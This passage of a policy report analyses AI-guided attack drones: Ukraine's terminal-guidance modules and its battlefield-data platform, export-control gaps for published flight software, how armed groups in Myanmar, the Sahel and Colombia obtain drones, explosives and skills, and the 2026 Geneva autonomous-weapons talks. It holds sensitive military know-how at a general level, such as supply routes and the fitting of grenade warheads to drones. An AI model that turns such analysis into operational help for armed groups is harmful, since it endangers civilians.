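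Even a modest gain in accuracy weakens controls on hardware, because the damage depends on the number of hits. Suppose a group can build 1,000 drones a month and 15 per cent hit their targets, for 150 hits. If better guidance raised the hit rate to 75 per cent, the group would need only 200 drones for the same result. A control on motors that cut the group's output by four-fifths would then leave the damage unchanged from before the improvement. With a smaller gain, from 30 to 60 per cent, the group could lose half its drones and still score as many hits as before.

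### How many drones have it, and where it fails

Ukraine set out to buy 10,000 drones with AI features in 2024, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly 2 million it built that year. By the end of 2025 NORDA alone had supplied more than 50,000 modules to frontline units. Ukraine was building 200,000 FPV drones a month by early 2025, so those modules would equip about 2 per cent of a year's output at that rate. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025) reported that Ukraine had rolled out dozens of such systems, some of them in thousands of drones. The New York Times found that drones under full human control were still far more common and caused most battlefield wounds.

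Use of AI targeting grew quickly in 2026. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, dates its large-scale use on FPV drones to 2025 and on larger fixed-wing drones, which attack supply lorries well behind the front, to 2026. RSIS's *Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research school, cites 130 analyst-assessed strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026 and notes that Russian jamming had not kept pace. In the same month Russia suffered its first monthly net loss of territory in years. The commentary connects the strikes to that loss, but the rise in strikes and the slower offensive could share another cause, and the count of 130 does not include drones that missed.

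Most known failures involve what the camera sees. Fog, rain, snow and darkness degrade the image, and dense streets confuse the software. Both armies put out inflatable tanks and false guns as decoys. Current systems usually hit a real tank, though not necessarily at a weak point. The NORDA demonstration that The New York Times watched took place in daylight over open fields, with one car to follow and no branches, power lines or traffic in the way.

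Defenders also adapt, so a model that works in one season may do badly in the next. The Institute for the Study of War noted in June 2025 that drones with machine-learning features still relied on people to identify targets and to retrain the models for new surroundings. For a militia, retraining may be a bigger obstacle than installing the software, since it requires new images and someone who can use them to train the model.

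### How far a person still chooses the target

Ukrainian policy is that a person makes every decision to strike, according to Pavlov and Hunder. CSIS found in its interviews that people still decided whether to engage and could normally override the software, at least while the link held.

The pilot's choice of target can be imprecise, however. A Ukrainian pilot told Pavlov and Hunder that his system had been trained on cars and motorcycles, and that if he set a point two or three kilometres from a car, the drone would adjust to the car during its approach. The pilot still intends to hit a particular vehicle, but the software finds it and might steer towards another car nearby instead.

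By August 2026, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence had listed, in *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, two of the most common uses of models trained on its data. One is terminal guidance. In the other, the drone enters a designated area, detects a target by itself and acts "in accordance with the mission logic". The ministry does not say whether a person has to approve the attack. If nobody does, the second use meets the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, whatever the official policy.

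Automation has gone furthest in interceptors, where the moral stakes are lower because the target is another drone. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom* reports that one developer can automate 95 per cent of a Shahed interception. The ministry wants computer vision and AI on every frontline drone as soon as possible.

### Why export law exempts published software

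Export controls apply to software. A company will normally need a licence to sell a foreign army an unpublished targeting program for attack drones, or a module containing the program. Published software is largely exempt. The Wassenaar and MTCR lists and EU law exclude software "in the public domain", and the US Commerce Department's regulations do not apply to most software that anyone can obtain freely.

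The exemption exists partly because licensing officers mainly assess who will receive the goods, and a public download has no particular recipient. Governments also wanted to avoid licensing ordinary science, in which researchers routinely publish code so that others can check their results. In the United States, the Constitution is also an obstacle to licensing published code, since a federal appeals court ruled in 2000, in a dispute over encryption, that the First Amendment protects source code.

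Legislators could narrow the exemption, as the United States has done for printable gun files, which need a licence before anyone posts them online. A similar rule for drone software would be hard to write because the same tracking program can serve a film crew, a rescue team or a weapon. A definition based on what the program does would cover all three uses, and one based on its stated purpose would miss any author who mentioned only filming.

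Other governments would also have to restrict the software, because contributors to these projects live in many countries and could keep publishing from any that refused. The Wassenaar Arrangement makes decisions by consensus, so Russia, a member that uses the same kinds of software in its own drones, could block a new control. The large code-hosting companies would need to remove forbidden projects and keep removing copies. These measures would not affect the versions already on people's computers, which are good enough to fly a drone today.

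American law covers some of the work of adapting downloaded software for weapons. The State Department's rules treat helping a foreign force to build or use a weapon as a "defense service", which needs a licence even when all the information involved is public. An engineer who adapted ArduPilot for a foreign militia could therefore break the law without sharing any secret information. Prosecutors would struggle to discover help given through messages between anonymous accounts, but skilled helpers are much scarcer than copies of the software, and some would be risking their careers.

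### Four proposals for restraint

The law mostly doesn't restrict publication, so the people who publish decide what to release. Righetti and Boulanin, a roboticist and an arms-control researcher, want the robotics community to govern itself. They treat openness as a matter of degree and think that closing research indiscriminately would do great damage. Their four-part plan applies differently to programs that have been public for years.

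Universities could teach future roboticists about misuse in their core technical courses without national coordination. This could make people think before they release something new. It would not have reached the hobbyists who wrote much flight software, because they needed no robotics degree, and it would not change the mind of somebody who intends to build a weapon. Bigun told The New York Times, "I think we created the monster", but he kept working because his country was under attack.

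Funders, journals and professional bodies would require or reward a risk assessment before release. One common method scores the likelihood of misuse and the severity of harm from one to three, multiplies the two scores, and treats the maximum of nine as grounds for drastic action. Righetti and Boulanin rank flight-control software as riskier than a surgical robot because it is easier to misuse and can do harm on a larger scale. But an author assessing a racing-drone program a decade ago could have given it a low score in good faith. The method is most useful when the military use is already clear, as it now is for software that navigates by camera or coordinates swarms.

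**Limits on spreading high-risk material.** Preprint sites and conferences could screen papers, and repositories could ask users to prove who they are and what they want the code for, as companies that make synthetic DNA already do. These checks would control code less well than DNA, because an approved user can pass on copies of the code, while a DNA company has to make and ship each order. For older programs, maintainers could at most restrict new versions and stop answering some questions, and the old versions would still work. Access checks make more sense for material that nobody has released yet, particularly trained targeting models and the images used to train them.

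One proposal is for developers to agree on uses they reject and write these red lines into licences, which would give them grounds to refuse offenders updates, sue them or blacklist them. Boston Dynamics forbids customers to arm its robots, and several manufacturers signed an open letter against weaponizing general-purpose machines. A company that sells and services robots can enforce such a rule to some degree. Open-source projects have more trouble because the accepted definition of open-source software rules out licences that forbid particular uses, and both Betaflight and ArduPilot have standard open-source licences. ArduPilot's code of conduct asks developers not to knowingly support turning systems that use it into weapons, but Ukrainian companies still use it in weapons.

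The four proposals would do little about basic flight control, route following and tracking, and Righetti and Boulanin do not claim that published work can be recalled. The proposals could make a difference to the next generation of software, especially general-purpose models that work on many kinds of robot with little engineering. Their smaller suggestion, to keep a systematic record of real cases of misuse, may be more useful in the short run, because nobody can currently say with confidence which open programs armed groups use, or for what.

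### Whether combat data is now the scarce input

Once the software is free, the wartime images used to train it to recognize targets become more valuable. In March 2026 Ukraine's government passed a resolution letting companies and allied states train models on its battlefield data. The Ministry of Defence's *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield* describes millions of annotated frames from tens of thousands of combat flights. Foreign governments and companies had been asking for access, according to Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026).

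Ukraine lets partner companies train models on the data inside a secure platform, Avengers Labs, without handing the data over. CEPA's *Ukraine's World-Beating Combat Library Opens for Business* reports that each company gets access to a selection suited to its needs, while the government keeps the full database. The ministry rejects applicants that have Russian owners or managers, do business in Russia, operate in occupied territory or are under sanctions. In September Britain became the first foreign government with access to the platform. Livingstone's (2026) *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* reports that up to a dozen British firms can propose projects, and that the ministry removes identifying details and delays the data to protect soldiers. In return, Britain is offering help from its universities, researchers and companies, according to the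 UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle-winning technology*.

Labelled footage is scarcer than raw footage. The platform holds about 5 million annotated frames from many different flights, equivalent to only about 46 hours of video at 30 frames a second. Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, reports that the company Enabled Intelligence will train models on 500,000 hours of footage from the war, but people still have to mark what the frames show. At one minute per frame, labelling 5 million frames would take 42 people a year of full-time work. An army or a well-funded company can pay for that, but most militias cannot.

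The ministry says that its detection system, which handles more than 100,000 drone video streams a month, finds 70 per cent of enemy targets in real time. The ministry gives no rate for false alarms. A false alarm wastes a few seconds for an analyst watching a screen, but it could cause a drone that attacks by itself to strike a civilian van.

In *Ukraine's AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand*, Steckler and Winter-Levy (2026) argue that the arrangement gives Ukraine lasting leverage. Partners who leave lose the new data that keeps their models current, and a single centre in the ministry can change or withdraw permission. They admit that battlefield data loses value as the fighting changes, that synthetic images are improving, and that the United States and Israel have combat data of their own. They consider the American and Israeli data a poor substitute, because most of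 it comes from overhead surveillance and operations against weaker enemies.

Combat data is easier to control than software in one respect, because a government holds it in one place and can check who uses it. In other respects it is a worse chokepoint. Russia gathers its own data, and some companies train on pictures from social media. ZIR trained its targeting model on open data and says the model can identify infantry, cars, artillery and tanks. Partners who train on a government's data also have to take the trained model away to put it on a drone, and the model retains much of the information from that data. Anyone who recovers the drone and breaks the encryption can use the model without access to the original data.

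Data scarcity also depends on the target. An army needs combat images to tell a camouflaged gun from a decoy at long range. Someone attacking civilians in the open needs them much less, because public image collections are full of ordinary cars and people, and simple tracking of a target that a pilot has picked needs none.

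## Explosives, skills and money in non-state armed groups

In 2020 a UN investigator counted at least 20 non-state armed groups that had reportedly obtained drones, armed or unarmed, and a later academic review put the number at 65. Both figures come from the *Global Report on the Acquisition, Weaponization and Deployment of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2024), which the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism wrote with Conflict Armament Research. Most of these groups could also get 3D printers and free software, yet few attack with drones more than occasionally. The rest probably lack explosives, trained people or money.

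### Bought, self-built and state-supplied drones

UNOCT asked governments how armed groups in their countries had obtained drones or tried to. Of the 21 that answered, 14 reported purchases from ordinary suppliers, 11 reported smuggling, 10 reported that groups made or modified drones themselves, and eight reported that a state supplied them. UNOCT did not check the answers, which also cover failed attempts, so they are better evidence of which routes exist than of how many drones arrive by each.

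Groups that build their own drones mostly depend on the same suppliers. Nine of the ten governments that reported home production also reported another route, most often the purchase of components. Building its own drones can give a group more range, a heavier load or a cheaper aircraft.

State supply removes that dependence. Iran has long armed the Houthi movement in Yemen, which killed several workers in an attack on Abu Dhabi in 2022. Export licensing cannot restrain a government that wants the goods to arrive, so other governments have to intercept them. Yemeni border officials found 548 wooden propellers in one smuggled shipment in April 2022 and 100 engines in another in January 2023.

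*How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones* (Horsey, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 90 per cent of drone attacks by non-state groups take place in the Middle East and North Africa, where several groups have state sponsors. It also calls Myanmar the most active drone theatre after Ukraine, which is hard to reconcile with that percentage unless the two claims rest on different counts. Myanmar's resistance is still the clearest example of a large drone force that no state supplied.

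### How Myanmar's resistance got its drones

The resistance combines ethnic armies that have fought the central government for decades with groups formed after the 2021 coup, many of them called People's Defence Forces. *The war from the sky* (2025), a study by the conflict-monitoring organization ACLED, dates the first reported resistance drone attack to December 2021. By mid-2025 ACLED had recorded more than 2,100 resistance drone strikes at over 600 places. The number of flights was much higher, because ACLED counts all the strikes on one place in one day as a single event and records strikes during battles separately.

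According to *How Myanmar's War Became the World's Second Biggest Drone Fight* (Arnold, 2026), most of the fighters' drones were Chinese agricultural models with six rotors, which some people in Myanmar had learned to use before the war. Fighters also bought smaller DJI models and fixed-wing drones from online shops and brought them across the Thai or Chinese border. They used 3D printers to help reassemble the drones.

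Some units also built their own aircraft. The Diplomat's *The Impact of Technological Weapons in the Myanmar Conflict* describes a 3D-printed fixed-wing drone, the Liberator, modelled on a Ukrainian one. It credits young fighters, including former engineering students, with much of this work. Experts abroad gave technical advice, and people from Myanmar living overseas sent money, often after watching videos of successful strikes.

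Drones had their largest effect in Operation 1027, an offensive that three ethnic armies launched in October 2023 after buying drones from Chinese dealers for months. Arnold estimates that they probably dropped more than 20,000 bombs on army positions, and The Diplomat reports over 25,000. Resistance forces held more than 40 per cent of Myanmar by the end of 2024. This was partly because the ethnic armies had prepared well and captured artillery as they advanced, and because the army was short of men. But the resistance had no jets, and drones gave it a way to bomb fortified hilltops that infantry could not take.

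Most of these drones flew home after dropping their bombs. Suppose, for illustration, that each one dropped 100 bombs before it was lost. The ethnic armies would then have needed 200 drones, costing about $600,000 in 2023 prices, to drop 20,000 bombs. Carrying the same number of bombs on one-way drones would have used up 20,000 sets of motors and batteries. A group that drops bombs therefore needs far fewer aircraft parts than one that flies FPV drones into targets, but just as many explosive charges.

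### How the junta caught up

The army copied its opponents, buying 2,000 to 3,000 agricultural drones from China in mid-2024 and setting up a drone directorate that July with Chinese and Russian help. At the price the resistance had paid a year earlier, the drones would have cost $6 million to $9 million. That was a small sum for a government that had oil and gas revenue and had received over $400 million worth of Russian arms in the first two years after the coup.

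The junta also tried to cut off its opponents' supplies. In September 2024 a deputy minister visiting China asked it to block exports of drone parts and other dual-use goods to the resistance, according to ACLED. China clamped down at the border in November, according to Arnold. An agricultural drone that cost about $3,000 in 2023 cost around $6,250 by mid-2025, so a unit with $100,000 in donations could buy 16 instead of 33.

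ACLED analyst Su Mon Thant (2026) reports in *Drone arms race intensifies in Asia Pacific* that resistance groups could no longer even buy batteries, and that the price of one drone rose from $500 to $6,000. That is a far steeper increase than the doubling in ACLED's study, but the two prices are probably for different types of drone.

Meanwhile the army installed jammers with a range of up to 1,000 metres at nearly all its major bases. One small group in the Sagaing region lost seven drones to jammers and went back to fighting on the ground. By late 2024 the resistance was carrying out fewer drone strikes and the army was carrying out more.

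It is unclear how much of the decline China caused. The jammers arrived in the same months, and the fall in Myanmar's currency made imports more expensive. The three ethnic armies had taken most of their home areas and, partly under Chinese pressure, had stopped advancing. One of them signed a ceasefire in January 2025.

Still, the clampdown appears to have hurt Myanmar's resistance more than China's licensing rules hurt Ukraine, even though Ukraine needed vastly more parts. Ukraine had hundreds of manufacturers, dealers in Poland and wealthy allies, while the resistance relied on smugglers, a few border crossings and donations. A small buyer can be easier to cut off than a large one if it has fewer supply routes.

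China was supplying the army at the same time, so it was not trying to stop drones from spreading. Arnold argues that China feared losing its investments, including oil and gas pipelines to Yunnan province, if the junta fell. The control thus helped to give the advantage to an army that often attacks civilians. By May 2025 the army's drone strikes had killed at least 191 people, at least 158 of them civilians.

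The resistance has kept some of its capability. *Myanmar resistance group says it hit a military air base* (Rising, 2026) reports that drone attacks on the base at Mandalay forced the adjacent international airport to close in September. Two months later, the army turned to FPV drones near the Thai border because stray shells had landed in Thailand and drawn protests, according to resistance officials quoted in *Myanmar Junta Deploys FPV Suicide Drones South of Myawaddy Following Frontline Losses* (Karen News, 2026).

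### The Islamic State, the Sahel and Colombia

The Islamic State was one of the first armed groups to organize the purchase and development of drones on a large scale. Researchers found 338 reports of its drone use in Iraq and Syria between September 2016 and February 2018, 262 of which involved offensive action. The group held cities for much of that time, which gave it workshops, staff and income. Losing those cities probably did more to end the programme than any control on drones.

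In the Sahel, the dry region south of the Sahara, the leading armed groups in drone use are JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate, and the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), a Tuareg separatist movement in northern Mali. Lyammouri and Milnes (2026), in *AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel*, analysed 245 drone incidents involving armed groups in seven West and Central African countries between September 2023 and July 2026, about seven a month. JNIM carries out the most strikes but has shown no new capability for over a year. It mostly uses drones that drop bombs and return, which conserves its stock. The FLA strikes less often but more skilfully.

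On 11 March 2026 the FLA sent about 25 drones in two waves against an army camp at Gao airport. Eighteen pilots flew the drones. Many accounts called the attack a swarm, but Lyammouri and Milnes note that it does not meet definitions that require autonomous aircraft. A Russian air-defence system reportedly shot down 12 of the drones. Satellite images from the next day show no major damage.

Colombian armed groups mostly fit explosives to commercial drones, including models made for photography, according to ABC News' *Drone attack kills 3 Colombian soldiers*. Counts of their attacks vary widely. The Guardian reports that ACLED counted 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025, while the defence ministry counted 61 and 333. The ministry has elsewhere given 115 for 2024. The Rio Times' *Drone Attacks Outpace Colombia’s Defences* (2026) reports 318 attacks by 1 October 2026, a pace of about 425 for the full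 year. If the 2025 and 2026 counts are comparable, attacks are still increasing, but much more slowly than in 2025.

Colombia's government introduced a bill in July 2025 to regulate the import, sale, use and registration of drones, according to the UN Mine Action Service (UNMAS, 2026). Registration could help investigators trace a recovered drone to a shop, but it would do less about smuggled drones.

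### Confirmed use of AI guidance

Very few uses of AI guidance by non-state groups have been confirmed. The governments that UNOCT consulted mentioned AI targeting as something they feared, and the main studies of Myanmar and the Sahel describe drones that people fly. The best-known possible exception is the Turkish Kargu in Libya, but it is still unclear whether any Kargu there chose a target by itself.

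Some descriptions don't make clear how much of the targeting is automated. Lyammouri and Milnes write that FLA footage shows operators "adjusting the lock" to hit a moving target again. That could refer to tracking software, though they present it as evidence of the operators' skill. ACLED writes that the Myanmar army's one-way drones hover, identify targets and attack, but doesn't say whether a pilot chooses the targets.

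Armed groups may be using more guidance software than anyone has documented. In Ukraine, technicians routinely take wrecked drones apart and publish what they find, but hardly anyone does this in Mali. Still, most armed groups have had little reason to use such software. Terminal guidance is mainly used to overcome jamming, and defenders tried to stop the drones in only ten of the 245 Sahel incidents. Myanmar's resistance did face heavy jamming, yet Arnold found that by 2025 it had not moved to fibre-optic drones. Groups short of money and parts may be slow to adopt guidance modules too.

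### Explosives as a chokepoint

An attack drone needs an explosive charge, and governments have controlled explosives for much longer than they have controlled drones. Security Council resolution 2370, adopted in 2017, calls on all states to keep weapons, drones and components of improvised bombs from terrorists. National authorities have to carry this out by restricting the chemicals used to make explosives and guarding military stocks.

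The European Union has restricted sales of such chemicals, known as precursors, since 2014. Rules that took effect in 2021 bar private buyers from getting some of them above set concentrations, or require a licence, and sellers must report suspicious purchases within 24 hours. The attackers in Paris in 2015, Brussels in 2016 and Manchester in 2017 still used an explosive that people can make from materials on general sale, according to UNIDIR. Sellers' reports give police a chance to find a plot early, but nobody can count the attacks that never took place because a buyer failed or gave up.

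Precursor rules are hardest to enforce where farmers need the same chemicals. Afghanistan banned one common fertilizer in 2010, but smugglers kept bringing it in from Pakistan. In Myanmar, the new resistance groups began with fertilizer bombs before they had drones.

Military explosives are better than homemade ones for an armed group in nearly every way, since they are more powerful, more predictable and already made. In 2023, states agreed on a voluntary UN framework for managing ammunition from manufacture to disposal, but such measures depend on governments controlling their own depots. After Muammar Gaddafi's government fell in 2011, weapons from Libyan stores spread across the Sahel. The FLA has since armed FPV drones with warheads from a common type of rocket-propelled grenade, which Lyammouri and Milnes note is widely available in the region. This gave it a way to attack armoured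 vehicles without buying special munitions.

In Myanmar, agricultural drones often carried mortar rounds, and groups that overran bases captured more heavy weapons and ammunition. Outside pressure did limit the supply of rifle ammunition, however. Arnold reports that China pressed ethnic armies along its border, which had been the main source, to stop supplying other groups. Groups that lost this supply struggled to defend their towns.

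Explosives are harder to obtain in peacetime than in war, largely because of the quantities needed. A group that uses 300 drones a month, each with a one-kilogram charge, needs 300 kilograms of explosive a month. Anyone trying to collect that much in a country at peace would probably attract attention, but in a civil war, one captured depot may hold many tonnes.

Explosives are therefore a reasonable chokepoint where the state functions, but a poor one where it has lost control of its ammunition. UNOCT's survey is consistent with this. Of 21 governments, 14 reported that groups had bought drones or tried to, but few had seen armed ones, and the most common use was surveillance. However, some of those groups, such as smugglers watching a border, may have wanted only a camera.

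### What practice teaches and how it spreads

Drone pilots learn by flying and crashing. Using Ukrainian training data adjusted for conditions in the Sahel, Lyammouri and Milnes estimate that the Gao attack required roughly 8,600 hours of training, about 180 practice drones and a support team of some 54 people. That is about 480 hours and ten practice drones for each of the 18 pilots, and seven practice drones for each drone in the attack.

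These figures come from a model and could be very inaccurate. In November 2024, after almost a year of planning, Myanmar's resistance sent 24 drones against an air base and a nearby army base at Meiktila. It lost a dozen drones across the trials and the attack, according to ACLED. The two attacks may have used very different aircraft, but the gap is large.

Lyammouri and Milnes conclude that a shortage of drones, not of ability, keeps armed groups in the Sahel from doing more damage. Yet they attribute the FLA's sparing use of drones at Kidal in April 2026 partly to a shortage of operators. The two shortages are hard to separate, because a group that cannot afford to crash ten drones training each pilot will have few good pilots.

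UNIDIR takes nearly the opposite view, calling knowledge the main enabler of improvised weapons, ahead of hardware. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the main constraint changes as a group gains experience. An inexperienced group cannot start without knowledge, however many drones it can buy. Once it has trained pilots, the number of drones limits how often it can attack.

Knowledge has moved quickly between groups. Islamic State affiliates in the Middle East passed drone skills to the branch in West Africa, and the Houthis helped al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen despite their religious differences. The Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan research institute, suggests that JNIM may have learned from former FLA members. In the Sahel, one group can now adopt a technique as little as two months after another. Myanmar's resistance has its own training body, Shar Htoo Waw, which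 also supplies materials to drone units.

Wars fought with many drones also train people who later take their skills elsewhere. Defense News' *Drug cartel operatives snuck into Ukraine for drone training* (2025) reports that Ukraine's security service was investigating whether Latin American cartel members had joined the country's International Legion to learn to fly FPV drones. The inquiry followed a warning from Mexican intelligence and later extended to Colombians. Armies can vet the foreigners they train more easily than governments can remove manuals from the internet. But vetting does not cover the many thousands of Ukrainians and Russians who already have these skills, although very few of them are likely to work for a cartel.

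Small Wars Journal, an American publication on irregular warfare, lists AI alongside individuals and online repositories as a source of know-how for cartels. This is plausible, but most published evaluations of AI systems concern biology, chemistry and cyberattacks, not drones. In these evaluations, recent models have generally helped beginners with planning and troubleshooting, while evidence about hands-on work is thinner and more mixed. A model can probably shorten the time a group spends on software and instructions, but the group still has to practise flying and obtain parts and explosives.

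Terminal guidance could reduce the need for skill more directly, since soldiers can learn to use some modules in a day, compared with an estimated 480 hours of training for each pilot at Gao. A group that obtained such modules would need less training time and fewer practice drones, so it could use more of its stock in attacks.

### Hundreds of drones or millions

The groups described here operate on a far smaller scale than the war in Ukraine. Colombian groups made about 35 attacks a month in the first nine months of 2026. Even if each attack used ten drones, which is probably far too many, they would need 1,400 motors a month, at four motors per drone. Ukraine's 200,000 FPV drones a month needed 800,000.

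Licensing officers can sometimes spot a shipment meant for a large programme. In May 2021 officials in the Philippines stopped an export of 117 boxes holding 900 kg of servomotors declared as robot parts. They refused the licence because they judged the motors to be better than any civilian robot would need.

| Input | Group using hundreds of drones | Group using thousands | State using millions |
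|---|---|---|---|
| Drones, motors and batteries | Controls raise the price but rarely stop purchases | A closed border can cut supply sharply | Only the main producing country can impose a serious limit |
| Explosives | Controls work where the state is at peace | Controls are weak once the group captures military stocks | The state has its own factories and stocks |
| Trained people | A few veterans are enough for simple attacks | A shortage limits complex attacks | The state can run training schools |
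| Money | Donations or crime may cover the cost | Higher prices directly reduce the number of drones | Higher prices matter, but the state can absorb them |
| Onboard computers | Resellers can supply enough | Cost and a lack of engineers are the likelier limits | Smuggled modules equip only part of the force |

Supply controls seem to affect groups that need thousands of drones the most. These groups have to buy regularly and in bulk, so they depend on a few dealers and crossings that a neighbouring government can close. They are also too poor to build a motor factory. Myanmar's resistance was in this position when China tightened border controls. A cell that wants ten drones can avoid the problem by buying them all at once, and a state can pay intermediaries or buy a factory, as Russian companies did.

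Lyammouri and Milnes argue that the Sahel's groups could approach Ukrainian volumes only by mobilizing industry or finding a state sponsor. None of them has an industry to mobilize. A sponsor could send finished drones, charges and instructors together, which would remove most of the limits in the table. Preventing such sponsorship may therefore matter more than further controls on parts, and it depends on diplomacy and sanctions against the sponsor rather than on licences.

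## Rules and defences that do not depend on stopping shipments

Licences and border checks apply before anyone has built a drone. Governments can also restrict how people use weapons, prosecute those who break the rules, and defend likely targets. These measures matter most against states and very small cells, where supply controls are weakest.

### The 2026 treaty talks in Geneva

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricts weapons that cause needless suffering or strike soldiers and civilians indiscriminately. It has 128 parties and five protocols, each covering a type of weapon, such as blinding lasers. The parties have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade, but they decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

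In 2023 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) told an expert group to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". The Dutch chair revised the draft from session to session. In November 2025, 44 states, including France and Germany, submitted a CCW working paper (2025) backing it as a basis for negotiations. By September 2026, 76 states backed it, 70 of them parties to the convention, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). That was a majority of the parties, but the rules require all of them to agree.

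The United States and Russia proposed changes and deletions at the group's final session. Le Poidevin (2026) reports in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that Washington had formally lobbied at least six governments about the text. The group agreed on a report, but it was weaker than most members wanted.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol to follow that year. Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, notes that their proposal left all specific prohibitions to the negotiators.

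The convention's review conference opened on 16 November 2026, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. The Swiss chair suggested two years of negotiations on a binding protocol, and most states agreed. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that by the early hours of Saturday 21 November, supporters of a treaty were offering to negotiate only "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by 3.30 a.m. both were gone from the text.

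The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. According to the legal news site Jurist, the expert group will draft it in 2027 and 2028, and governments will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, also describes a softened agreement without a commitment to binding rules.

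The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty. The group now has to draft an instrument rather than just elements of one, which is some progress, but the governments that weakened the mandate can also block the result in 2028.

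### Arguments for and against a binding treaty

Published counts of supporters differ because they measure different things. Automated Decision Research, which monitors states' positions for the Stop Killer Robots campaign, lists 130 states that have expressed general support for a binding instrument, whether or not they are parties to the convention. The campaign counted 98 states at the review conference that supported negotiating one or were open to it. It puts the number of opponents at about a dozen.

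The United States set out its reasons for opposing a treaty in a paper of 4 November. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, reports that Washington wanted five more years of work on a non-binding instrument. It argued that governments could adopt and update non-binding rules faster, and that a treaty would create separate legal regimes for countries that ratified it and those that did not. It also argued that nobody had shown autonomous weapons to be inherently indiscriminate, and that autonomy, used properly, can reduce the risk to civilians. Breaking Defense (2023) described an earlier American concern that a treaty would constrain only the countries that complied with it.

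Russia says that existing humanitarian law covers these weapons and that any rules must take account of states' defence interests. Israel also opposes binding rules, and India and Turkey prefer guidelines. China has said since 2018 that it supports a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defines them so narrowly that few real systems would qualify. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Russia, United States expected to oppose placing limits on autonomous weapons*, Britain, France and Germany proposed negotiations that left the legal form open.

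Supporters of a treaty reply that the drafters of the existing laws of war did not have automated targeting in mind. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and any system whose effects humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control. Such a ban could still allow interceptors that attack other drones.

The American point about speed has some merit, because drone makers change their designs within months while the CCW has taken more than a decade to reach this stage. But a rule that software must not select human targets would not need rewriting for each new model. The claim about reducing harm to civilians is harder to assess, because the published figures on AI-guided drones in Ukraine count hits on targets, not civilian deaths.

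### What bans did to chemical weapons and landmines

Governments banned chemical weapons and landmines in the 1990s, although small groups have made both. The usual objection to banning autonomous weapons, that anyone can build one and so only the law-abiding would give them up, could also be made against those bans.

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and now has 193 parties. It defines a chemical weapon mainly by purpose, so companies can sell chlorine to purify water even though using it to poison people is banned. International inspectors check civilian chemical plants, and by July 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. The ban has not stopped all states from using chemical weapons. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and its forces later dropped chlorine on towns. But companies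 do not advertise nerve gas at arms fairs, and governments accused of using chemical weapons now deny it.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, made sarin and released it in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo underground in 1995, killing about 20 people and injuring thousands. The Chemical Weapons Convention was not yet in force, so the attacks are weak evidence that it fails. They do show what a group can manage on its own. Aum had trained chemists, a purpose-built plant and a lot of money, yet its sarin was impure and it made far less than it had planned. The Islamic State later made mustard gas while the convention was in force, in territory where no government could enforce it.

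Treaties that ban weapons apply to non-state groups only through national law. Japan had no specific law against making sarin until its parliament passed one a few weeks after the 1995 Tokyo subway attack. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires every member to have such laws, which allow police to arrest people before they use a weapon.

Landmines are a closer parallel to cheap drones because armed groups can make them from common materials. In 1996 the CCW's members tightened their rules on mines but could not agree on a ban. Canada then invited willing states to negotiate outside the CCW, and they signed the Mine Ban Treaty in Ottawa the following year. Some campaigners now want states to take the same route for autonomous weapons.

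Members of the Ottawa treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled anti-personnel mines. More than 50 countries once produced such mines, and about a dozen still do or reserve the right to. Legal trade in them has almost disappeared. Recorded casualties from mines and other explosive remnants fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013. They have since risen to more than 5,000 a year, partly because armed groups in Syria, Afghanistan and elsewhere planted large numbers of improvised mines. The treaty has therefore done much less to limit homemade mines than factory-made ones.

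The largest military powers, the United States, Russia and China, never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, and Russia has laid mines across much of occupied Ukraine. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland joined when they thought they could do without mines, but in 2025 all five decided to leave because of the threat from Russia.

A ban on autonomous weapons would probably work in much the same way. It could discourage governments from ordering them in bulk and companies from selling them openly, but it would not stop a cell from adapting ten drones. The ban would still be useful, because armies use drones by the million, while most armed groups use hundreds. The argument that anyone can build one is therefore a poor reason to reject a treaty.

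A ban on autonomous weapons may not hold because the weapons are useful to armies. Modern armies had found little use for nerve gas by the time it was banned, but jamming gives both sides in Ukraine a strong incentive to let software finish an attack. Most proposed bans would still allow terminal guidance towards a target that a person has chosen, so a government could mass-produce legal drones and later remove the human choice with a software update.

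### How to check a rule about software

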